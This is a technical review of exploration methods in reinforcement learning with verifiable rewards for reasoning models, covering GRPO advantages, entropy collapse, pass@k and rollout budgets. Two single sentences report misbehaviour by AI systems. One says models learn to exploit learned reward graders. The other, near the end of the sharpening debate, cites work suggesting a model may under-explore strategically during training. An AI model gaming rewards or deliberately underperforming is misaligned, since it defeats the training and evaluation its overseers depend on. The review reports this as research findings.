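# Exploration in reinforcement learning for reasoning models: branching, tree search, temperature schedules and diversity rewards compared

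## How reasoning models are trained on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming problems with tests. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the right ones more likely, so nobody has to write out a worked solution. RLVR is now the usual way to produce reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. An early and influential example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its experimental model R1-Zero, trained from a base model with RLVR alone, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% during training on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

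The algorithm can only reinforce what the model writes. If a change of coordinates would solve a geometry problem but none of the sampled attempts tries one, the update for that problem contains nothing that favours it. Exploration means anything that widens the range of attempts. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, an action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the next state as the old text with that token appended. In robotics or games, some of the variety comes from the environment, but here all of it comes from the model's choice of tokens, so a model that becomes too sure of its choices stops exploring.

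Generating attempts also takes up much of the training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects measurements from systems that wait for every attempt to finish before updating the model. In those systems, generation took from roughly 70% to more than 90% of each step's time. In the paper's own runs, which had shorter outputs, the shares were 49% and 58%. The practical problem is therefore how to get attempts worth learning from with a limited amount of sampling.

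### The loop

The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over the next token given the text so far. A rollout is one complete attempt at a prompt. The rollouts sampled for one prompt in one training step form a group, and G is the size of the group. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The trainer draws a batch of B prompts.
2. An inference engine, software built for fast text generation, samples G rollouts for each prompt, B × G in all.
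3. A verifier gives every rollout a reward, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The trainer converts rewards into advantages, which measure how much better each rollout did than the average of its group.
5. The trainer adjusts the weights so that the tokens of above-average rollouts become more probable and the tokens of below-average ones less so.
6. The inference engine loads the new weights, and the next batch begins.

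To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question. It generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 mini-batches of 512, with one update on each. The run lasted 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million rollouts. Each rollout was limited to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. A rule-based verifier compared the answer in a prescribed place with the known one, or compiled the code and ran the tests, and added a reward for correct formatting. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for these tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit such graders in large-scale training.

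The rollout budget is the total sampling allowed, measured in rollouts, tokens or time. Budgets that are equal by one measure can be very unequal by another, because rollouts differ in length. Where the update waits for all the rollouts, the slowest one determines how long it waits.

### The GRPO advantage

The standard algorithm for steps 4 and 5 is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of comparable size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the group. Rollout i, with reward rᵢ, gets the advantage

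Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the G rewards of the group.

In a group of 8 rollouts with 2 correct answers, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. (Software that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator gives +1.62 and −0.54.) Every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, so the step that solved the problem gets no more credit than the opening words.

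Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a handy identity for right-or-wrong rewards. Leaving clipping and penalty terms aside, the update from one prompt points from the average wrong rollout toward the average correct one, and its multiplier is exactly the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k)) / G for k correct answers. For a group of 8:

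| Correct answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A lone success in a group of rollouts gets a large advantage, but a prompt changes the model most when half of its rollouts succeed. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that GRPO's division by the standard deviation weights questions unequally according to difficulty, and that averaging each rollout's loss over its length adds another bias.

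The update itself has a brake. One batch of rollouts usually serves for several updates, so the model drifts away from the version that wrote them. For each token the trainer computes the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the current weights and its probability under the weights that generated it, and then maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where clip holds ρ between the two bounds. With the common setting ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once ρ passes 1.2. A token that started at probability 0.01 therefore gets no further push beyond 0.012, which is why *DAPO* (2025), a GRPO variant from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, loosens the upper bound. GRPO in its original form also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, and DAPO leaves that out.

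### How often a group is informative

The last row of the table is where exploration enters. When all rollouts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward-based signal, although it has used its full share of the budget. Such a group is a zero-advantage group. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, all G succeed with probability p^G and all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the group contains both right and wrong answers with probability

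1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With G = 8, the probability that a group contains both correct and incorrect answers, and so carries any signal, is 0.99 at a success rate of p = 0.5 but 0.15 at p = 0.02. At p = 0.02, it takes about 54 rollouts on average to get one such group. The formula is symmetric, so a prompt with a success rate of 0.98 wastes just as many rollouts, but the model has little left to learn from that prompt. Finding a new solution would matter for the prompts at 0.02.

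When each rollout succeeds with probability p = 0.02, doubling the group from 8 to 16 rollouts raises the chance of at least one correct answer to 0.28, but it also doubles the sampling compute. A sampling method that raises p to 0.04 gives the same chance with no extra rollouts. Much of the interest in exploration methods comes from this possible saving, but a sampler that makes rollouts more varied can also lower p.

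The waste is large on real problem sets. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with solve rates measured from 64 attempts each by Llama-3.1-8B. They found that 44% of groups would be zero-advantage at G = 8, and 17% would still be at G = 64. They concluded that no group size would help with 11.2% of the problems, because the model solved them either every time or never. That is too strong for the never-solved problems, since a model with a true success rate of 0.01 on a problem would fail all 64 attempts about half the time. DAPO discards zero-advantage groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full.

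A group of sampled responses needs a mix of rewards to be useful, but a mix alone is not enough. Kim and No (2026) point out in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* that a group of near-duplicates gives a narrow signal even when the rewards differ, because the verifier can compare only the responses that were sampled.

### Token entropy and temperature

Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. At a given position it is

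H = −Σ P(v) ln P(v)

summed over every token v in the vocabulary. Four equally likely tokens give ln 4 = 1.39. If one of the four has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. Reports of a training run usually quote the average over all generated tokens.

Entropy collapse is a rapid fall of this average during training, after which the rollouts become nearly alike. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes it as probability concentrating on a limited subset of the vocabulary. DAPO's developers saw it in their first GRPO runs, where the responses in some groups were almost identical. Suppose a model chooses between an algebraic and a geometric approach with a single token. If both are equally likely, the entropy there is 0.69, and a group of 8 rollouts has a 99% chance of containing both approaches. If training shifts the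 probabilities to 98% and 2%, the entropy falls to 0.10 and the chance of containing both falls to 15%. The collapse also reinforces itself, because an approach that rarely appears has few chances to receive a positive advantage.

Temperature is the oldest control over this. The model computes a score, or logit, h(v) for every token, and the sampler divides all the logits by a temperature τ before converting them into probabilities with the softmax function:

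P(v) = exp(h(v)/τ) / Σ exp(h(w)/τ)

where the sum runs over every token w. For three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Token probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.02 |

Raising the temperature flattens the distribution at every position, including those where only one token makes sense. It changes what the sampler draws but not the weights, so a collapsed policy remains collapsed even if its samples look more varied at τ = 1.2.

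### Pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem with success rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a benchmark score is the average over problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k with larger k shows which problems the model can still solve at all, so it is the usual measure of exploration.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming problems that the Codex model solved in a single try with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The probability of at least one success in eight tries, called pass@8, is almost exactly 1 for the first problem, 0.77 for the second and 0.04 for the third. In training, a group of G tries is informative if it contains both successes and failures. The probability of this is pass@G minus p^G, where p is the probability of success in a single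 try. On hard problems p^G is close to zero, so the probability of an informative group is almost equal to pass@G. For the three Codex problems, with groups of eight, it would be 0.57, 0.77 and 0.04.

Plugging a measured success rate into the pass@k formula gives estimates that are too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct answers among 16 samples, this estimator gives a pass@8 of 0.77, while plugging in the measured rate gives 0.66. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Let It Calm* that at k = 64, any success rate above about 0.07 gives a pass@k of at least 0.99, so differences between models in pass@64 come almost entirely from problems they very rarely solve.

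### On-policy and off-policy sampling

Sampling is on-policy when the rollouts come from exactly the policy that the trainer is updating, and off-policy when they come from a different distribution. The gap between the two distributions is called the off-policy mismatch. Most ways of forcing more exploration widen this gap because they change the sampler.

In the temperature example, if the sampler runs at τ = 2 while the trainer updates the policy at τ = 1, the least likely token is sampled with probability 0.19, though the policy gives it 0.09. An uncorrected update therefore counts that token about twice as often as it should. Importance sampling corrects this by multiplying each token's contribution by the policy's probability divided by the sampler's, here 0.09 / 0.19, or about 0.5.

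Some mismatch between sampling and training exists even when the sampler is unmodified. The last of R1-Zero's 16 mini-batches came from weights 15 updates old. In asynchronous systems, where generation and training run at the same time, the inference engine can also lag several gradient steps behind, as *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) notes. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap that remains even with identical weights, because the inference engine and the trainer round numbers differently and so assign different probabilities to the same token. The effect is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks are used.

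Yu and colleagues distinguish two ratios. The update ratio compares new weights with old ones inside the trainer, and clipping handles it. The mismatch ratio compares trainer and engine at the same old weights, and needs a separate correction. Exact correction is unbiased but has high variance. On one trained mixture-of-experts model, the factor by which a token's probability differed between trainer and engine averaged about 7, while its square averaged 9.2 million, so a few tokens can dominate an update. Practitioners therefore usually cap the ratio and accept some bias. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that distinguishing lag from engine error requires the trainer's log-probabilities at the old weights, so a run has to store or recompute them.

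### Where a practitioner can intervene

Someone who wants more exploration from a fixed budget can change the loop in five places:

- The division of the budget: how many prompts to try, how many rollouts each one gets, and which groups to keep.
- The loss: clipping bounds, token weights or entropy terms that slow the loss of randomness.
- The sampler: the temperature, constant or varying, and any other reshaping of the token probabilities.
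- The shape of the rollouts: G separate attempts, branches from a shared beginning, or whole trees.
- The reward: a diversity bonus for rollouts that differ from the others or from earlier ones.

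## Telling whether a training run lacks exploration

A flat reward curve has several possible causes. The model may never sample a correct rollout on the prompts that matter, it may already have mastered its prompts, or its rollouts may have degenerated into text without an answer. More exploration helps only in the first case, so it is worth diagnosing the cause before changing the sampler.

### All-wrong and all-correct groups

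The share of zero-advantage groups is easy to log, but it needs to be split into all-wrong and all-correct groups, because the total can stay constant while a run shifts from one kind to the other. All-wrong groups suggest missing exploration, while all-correct groups mean that the prompts have become too easy. A trainer that discards these groups, as DAPO does, has to count them before filtering.

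Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data), with groups of 8 rollouts per problem. The share of groups with at least 7 correct rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. After epoch 5, success on the training problems rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, but accuracy on held-out problems stayed at about 72%. More exploratory sampling would do little for prompts the model already solves almost every time, and using harder prompts or stopping earlier would help more.

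An all-wrong group is weak evidence that the model cannot solve the problem. Chen, Zheng and colleagues calculate that a problem with a pass@256 of 0.99 still produces an all-wrong group of 8 in 86.6% of cases. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, therefore sorts prompts by the base model's success rate before training starts. Converted into success rates per rollout, the four classes look like this:

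| Class | Success rate per rollout | Chance of an all-wrong group of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved-easy | above 0.6 | under 0.1% |
| Reachable | 0.10 to 0.6 | 0.1% to 43% |
| Boundary | about 0.002 to 0.10 | 43% to 98% |
| Out of reach | below about 0.002 | over 98% |

Better exploration can help most on boundary prompts, because correct solutions exist but small groups of samples usually contain none. Distinguishing boundary prompts from out-of-reach ones takes hundreds of samples per prompt, so in practice one would do this on a subset of prompts.

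### Token entropy

Falling token entropy is the usual sign of lost exploration. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) tested how well entropy tracks performance. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same 8,000 problems for one epoch, with 8 rollouts per prompt at temperature 1.0. Runs of the same model size differed only in the training objective, which was GRPO, DAPO or one of four variants that treat entropy or credit differently. The results below are percentages on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy is for greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and "strategies kept" compares the variety of correct strategies with the untrained model's.

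| Objective | 3B accuracy | 3B pass@64 | 3B strategies kept | 7B accuracy | 7B pass@64 | 7B strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.6 | 92.8 | 100.0 | 36.0 | 94.8 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 71.8 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 64.4 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 77.2 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 72.8 | – | 93.5 |
| KL-Cov | 62.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 68.6 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
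| EP-GRPO | 61.4 | 93.2 | 99.9 | 73.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| GTPO | 61.0 | 85.6 | 83.7 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training and still came within three points of GRPO's accuracy at both sizes. At 3B, Clip-Cov finished with one of the lowest entropies and the highest accuracy, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and scored lower. The accuracy rankings did not match the entropy rankings, and they changed between the two sizes. Some of that change is probably noise, since each configuration ran with a single seed and some of the other benchmarks were so small that one problem moved the score by 3.3 points.

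The GTPO rows also give a reason not to ignore entropy altogether. GTPO, whose entropy was near zero, had the lowest pass@64 and kept the fewest strategies at both sizes. Its accuracy barely reflected this loss of coverage.

Average entropy is ambiguous because it mixes correct and incorrect rollouts. If p is the success rate, the average for a prompt is

H = p × H(correct) + (1 − p) × H(incorrect)

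Average entropy can fall during training because more rollouts are correct, even if neither correct nor incorrect rollouts have become less varied. For example, if correct rollouts have an entropy of 0.3 and incorrect ones 0.6, raising the success rate from 30% to 70% lowers the average from 0.51 to 0.39. Yu, Li and Wu found that incorrect rollouts had higher entropy in all 12 trained models. Because hard problems might produce both more failures and more uncertainty, they repeated the comparison within questions that had at least eight rollouts of each kind, which left only 40 to 57 questions per model. Incorrect rollouts still had higher entropy in all 12 models, and the confidence interval excluded equality in 10.

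Plotting entropy separately for correct and incorrect rollouts is therefore more informative than plotting the average. If the average falls because the model makes fewer errors, that is just learning. A drop among correct rollouts is worth investigating, although it may only mean that the model has settled on one way of phrasing the same solution.

*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers the rollout branching factor, a measure related to entropy but easier to interpret. It counts how many of the most likely tokens are needed to reach 95% of the probability at a position. Probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 give a branching factor of 3, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 give 2. Like entropy, it doesn't measure whether the extra options are useful.

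### Pass@1 against pass@k

Evaluating saved checkpoints with many samples per problem shows whether accuracy has come at the expense of coverage. The typical sign is that pass@1 rises or levels off while pass@k at large k falls. In the 20-epoch run by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, pass@1 averaged over two harder benchmarks moved only from 37.3% to 37.7% after epoch 5, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, a drop that tracking pass@1 alone would have missed.

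Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k, since a model given enough attempts may reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked for this by hand in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looking at problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing was a minor problem on these benchmarks, but it would be worse on tasks with only a few possible answers.

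Formatting is another source of error. Chen, Zheng and colleagues accepted a response if any boxed expression in it matched the correct answer, which raised the base model's scores on every benchmark. Part of the apparent improvement in reasoning after a short run therefore comes from the model learning to put its answer where the verifier checks for it.

The net change in pass@k also hides how many problems the model gained and lost. Of 976 held-out problems, the base model in that study failed 265 in all 256 attempts. After training, the model solved 38 of those 265 but failed every attempt on 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved. Sampling noise would produce some of these gains and losses even if the model had not changed. If a problem goes from 0 to c correct answers in 256 attempts, the probability that all c would fall in the later set of attempts by chance is C(256, c) / C(512,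 c), which is 0.5 for one correct answer and about 0.03 for five.

Only 3 of the 38 newly solved problems had five or more correct answers after training, so there is little evidence that the model found new solutions in that run. The evidence for losses is stronger, since 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five correct answers before training. Losses also outnumbered gains by 152 to 38, whereas an unchanged model would produce about as many of each.

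### Similarity of rollouts

Pass@k does not show whether a model can solve a problem in one way or five. Counting distinct final answers is an easy substitute, but a mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, so this count falls as accuracy rises. Deng and colleagues found that answer diversity on 60 AIME problems fell after supervised fine-tuning (training on worked solutions) and fell much further after reinforcement learning. Some of that decline may reflect fewer wrong answers. Measures based on wording can mistake one derivation for two when rollouts phrase it differently.

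For the "strategies kept" column, Yu, Li and Wu grouped only the correct solutions that a judge model rated sound, sorting them by core mathematical strategy. Human auditors checked the grouping. The effective number of strategies is exp(H), where H is the entropy of the distribution over groups. Two equally common strategies give 2. If the split shifts to 90% and 10%, the effective number falls to 1.38, so the model has kept 69% of its variety.

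Every trained model with a reported measure lost some variety. Models that kept more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across six models at 3B and 1.00 across five at 7B, but samples this small can only suggest a link. At 7B, DAPO kept fewer strategies than GRPO and was more accurate, so losing variety doesn't necessarily lower greedy accuracy.

### Malformed outputs

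A malformed rollout contains no answer that the verifier can extract, often because the model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. Such rollouts can count as diverse under any measure that ignores correctness. In the 7B Clip-Cov run, the share of responses with a boxed answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0% between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Over the same steps, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% and responses grew to the token limit. In most groups every rollout then failed, which left little signal to help the run recover.

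A high malformed share can come from gibberish, from sound solutions that hit the length limit, or from answers put in the wrong place, which is common in base models before training. Checking response lengths and reading a few rollouts usually shows which problem it is. Malformed rollouts also distort the group statistics. For example, a group with four correct and four truncated rollouts has non-zero advantages, but its update mainly teaches the model to finish in time.

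### Rescued and lost prompts

Many researchers use pass@k after training to judge how well a method explores. In *SPS*, for example, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) use pass@128 and find that it does not rise steadily with more GRPO training steps. This evidence is indirect, because exploration concerns which rollouts the model sampled during training, while pass@k measures the policy after the updates. A run may find new solutions but reinforce them so strongly that the policy narrows, and pass@k then falls even though exploration worked. Evaluation also usually uses different problems and a different temperature from training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues evaluated at 0.6, as did Yue and colleagues.

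Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, propose a test on the training rollouts themselves. It runs a method alongside GRPO and compares their groups prompt by prompt:

- A prompt is rescued if the method produces at least one correct rollout and GRPO produces none.
- A prompt is lost if GRPO produces at least one correct rollout and the method produces none.

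The number to report is rescued prompts minus lost prompts, because chance alone produces many of both. If two identical samplers each draw groups of 8 on a prompt with a success rate of 0.02, the prompt counts as rescued with probability 0.13 and as lost with the same probability. Reporting only the rescues would therefore make a new sampler look useful even if it were identical to the old one. If the new sampler doubles the success rate to 0.04, the probability of a rescue rises to 0.24 and the probability of a loss falls to 0.11.

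The methods being compared need the same number of rollouts, so Venkatkrishna and colleagues cut GRPO's group size to 4 to match the other method's. They also compared how many malformed and incorrect rollouts each method produced, which shows what the added variety consists of. In their runs, token entropy fell steeply even for a method that kept rescuing prompts throughout training, so the entropy curve alone would have wrongly suggested a lack of exploration.

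Once two runs have trained for a while, they are different models, so a rescue in this test may come from better learning earlier in training rather than broader sampling now. Running both samplers from the same checkpoint would separate the two explanations. The test also doesn't count a second, different solution to a prompt that GRPO already solves.

### New solutions or sharper old ones

Many of these measurements come from a dispute over what RLVR can achieve. If RLVR only makes solutions the model can already produce more likely, exploration methods can do little more than speed up training or preserve coverage.

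Yue and colleagues argued for this view by comparing base models with RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models had higher pass@k at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew to the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. During one run, pass@1 on the training set rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell. On the 2024 AIME, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could.

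They also raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, which improved pass@k a little but did not close the gap. Training with 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 did not close it either. Fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model did raise the whole pass@k curve above the base model's. There is less evidence for their claim that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning paths, since they analyzed response probabilities on two problems.

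Zhou explains the crossing curves as a sampling failure. With exact expected rewards, training would make any correct solution more probable, however rare it was. With groups of 8, a rare solution seldom appears, and updates from other prompts can push it further out of reach before the model ever receives a reward for it. This predicts that the losses fall mainly on boundary prompts, and a diagnostic study of 3,000 prompts agreed. On this account the shrinking coverage is itself a symptom of too little exploration. Chen, Zheng and colleagues add an intervention that points the same way. When they updated only on all-wrong groups, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. (GRPO's advantages would be zero there, so they used a loss that penalises every wrong rollout.)

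One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the runs they studied were too short. ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged training, argues that earlier experiments covered narrow domains and stopped before real exploration could happen, as summarised in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that ProRL's gains came on tasks where the base model did poorly, in particular puzzles with shapes made of letters. It also reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved nothing in 128 attempts per problem on one family of programming puzzles, but solved all 100 test instances after training in stages. Ordinary GRPO would have had almost no signal to start from, so the staging probably mattered as much as the length of training.

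Another reply is that RLVR can combine known skills into new ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model invented string functions and then trained it with reinforcement learning on compositions of them. The model generalized to compositions it had not seen, including ones of more than two functions. Next-token training on the same data did not achieve this, nor did reinforcement learning on single functions alone. Similarly, in *OMEGA* (2025), models that reached high accuracy on separate mathematical skills usually failed on problems that combined them.

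Researchers don't yet know how much composition a model must learn before reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended the chains of sub-problems a model could solve from two parts to between three and five, but only if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without those examples it brought no improvement, which is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training a 4B model on pairs of linked mathematics problems raised its accuracy on chains of three from 40.27% to 69.39%. These figures are average accuracy, which sharpening could also raise, so they are weak evidence about coverage.

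The clearest evidence for new solutions comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch on single steps of an artificial rewriting system, so they knew everything it had seen. They then set problems whose step-by-step solution exceeded the token limit, so only a shortcut could work. On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts, but after GRPO it solved such problems within 16 attempts. Results were similar for Qwen3-4B on logic circuits that were too long to solve step by step. It rarely solved them in 1,024 attempts before GRPO, but afterward it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 within 16 attempts at four increasing levels of difficulty. Every success used a valid shortcut that combined several steps.

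They also compared GRPO with fine-tuning on the model's own successful rollouts. The fine-tuned model tried many shortcuts, but most were invalid. Fine-tuning taught it to copy whole successful rollouts, including their errors, while GRPO also penalised patterns that were common in failures. More variety would not have fixed this, which is a reason to distrust any measure that counts different attempts without checking whether they are valid.

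*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) may reconcile these findings. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only if pretraining had included little of the task and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Pretraining has often covered the material in standard mathematics benchmarks more heavily than that. The order of training may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning on the same questions produced sharpening, while reinforcement learning directly from a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32.

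The newest evidence for sharpening does not overturn this. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%, but simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activations became no better at detecting reasoning errors. Bangera and Gupta conclude that the model had the knowledge from the start, which fits a model that could already solve 94.5% of the problems in 256 attempts. But a starting score that high leaves almost no room for new solutions to appear, and coverage rose instead of shrinking.

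The disagreement is partly about what "already there" means. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce almost any solution. Someone planning a run needs to know whether correct solutions appear within the groups that the budget allows. On well-covered mathematics with ordinary settings, the evidence favours sharpening with some loss of coverage. On unfamiliar tasks with problems of graded difficulty, RLVR has produced solutions that the starting model did not find in a thousand attempts. Even a thousand failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) add in *Exploration Hacking* that a model may under-explore strategically, so a training run that fails to find a behaviour doesn't prove that the model is incapable of it either.

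## Dividing rollouts among prompts, attempts and updates

The total number of rollouts in a run is

C = B_p × n × M

where B_p is the number of prompts per step, n is the number of rollouts per prompt (the group size, written G so far) and M is the number of sampling steps. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts, for example, came from 512 × 16 × 650. A run with 32 prompts and 256 rollouts per prompt would cost the same. It would find much rarer solutions on the prompts it visited, but it would visit only a sixteenth as many.

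### How large the groups should be

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of this trade-off, *IsoCompute Playbook*, using about 120,000 Nvidia H200 GPU-hours. They mainly trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and checked the results on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used an easy set of 6,000 mathematics problems that the starting model solved in 30% to 60% of attempts, and a hard set of 5,000 that it solved at most once in 16 attempts. They tried 32 to 1,024 prompts per step and 8 to 2,048 rollouts per prompt, with a learning rate proportional to the square root of the batch size and different regularisation for the two sets. For each compute budget, they looked for the number of rollouts per prompt, n, that gave the highest average accuracy on held-out problems of the same difficulty.

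The best n rose with the budget and then levelled off. Small groups improved faster at first, since they allow more updates on the same budget, but they stopped improving sooner. On the easy set, with 32 prompts per step, n = 512 was best at the largest budgets, and raising n to 2,048 gave no further gain. On the hard set, the best n levelled off at a lower value, and n = 512 ended with lower accuracy than smaller groups.

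Harder problems call for smaller groups because average accuracy combines coverage, or how many problems the model can solve at all, with reliability, or how consistently it solves them. Cheng and colleagues measured coverage by counting the problems solved at least once in four attempts, and reliability by counting those solved all four times. On the hard set, large groups improved coverage, while smaller groups were better for reliability. On the easy set the pattern reversed, because a small group already contains a correct answer and extra rollouts mostly make the model more consistent. On problems that the starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, large groups kept increasing coverage, but reliability was highest at n = 64. Solving new problems in a hard set therefore calls for a larger n than getting the best average score on it.

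In theory, more updates are better than larger groups when training on a single problem. The result is different with many problems, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to interference, where an update that helps one problem harms another. After training with groups of 8, the model almost never solved some of the easy problems, although it had started with a solve rate of at least 30% on all of them. Groups of 128 spread the improvement more evenly with the same compute.

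Larger groups also give a more precise estimate of the average reward, so the researchers tested whether this explains the benefit. They sampled 256 rollouts, computed advantages from all of them, and trained on a random 64. This did about as well as ordinary groups of 64 and worse than training on all 256. They conclude that the benefit comes from broader exploration. But training on 64 rollouts instead of 256 also makes the gradient noisier, so the test rules out the more precise average as the cause but doesn't separate the effect of exploration from that of gradient noise.

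The plateau values depend on the training set size and the model. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best n on the easy set stopped at 256, and 512 led to overfitting. On easy problems, the other two models levelled off or got worse at n = 128. Hardware also limited each step to 65,536 rollouts on the easy set and 16,384 on the hard set. With 1,024 prompts per step, n could therefore not exceed 64 on the easy set or 16 on the hard set, so the low optimum at that batch size may only reflect the limit.

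On a small task, large groups can also add little accuracy for the extra rollouts. *C-GRPO* (2026) reports that increasing GRPO's fixed group size from 8 to 128 rollouts per prompt raised accuracy on GSM8K by 2.5 points, from 52.8% to 55.3%. Accuracy was 54.2% with groups of 16 and 54.8% with groups of 32.

The number of prompts per step (B_p) mattered less than the number of rollouts per prompt (n). On the easy set, accuracy varied by 9.2% across values of n and by 1.9% across values of B_p. On the hard set, it varied by 3.1% and 2.2%, respectively. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing n for the available budget, setting B_p to the smallest value that trains stably, and using the rest of the budget for more steps. If the hardware fixes B_p × n, a short run should favour more prompts and a long run more rollouts per prompt, although this pattern was irregular on the hard set.

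### What an uneven split can gain

So far every prompt has received the same n. Suppose instead that a step has 16 rollouts for two prompts, one with a success rate of 0.5 and the other with 0.05. The formula 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ gives the chance that each group contains both right and wrong answers:

| Split (p = 0.5 / p = 0.05) | Chance at p = 0.5 | Chance at p = 0.05 | Expected informative groups |
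|---|---|---|---|
| 11 / 5 | 0.999 | 0.226 | 1.225 |
| 8 / 8 | 0.992 | 0.337 | 1.329 |
| 6 / 10 | 0.969 | 0.401 | 1.370 |
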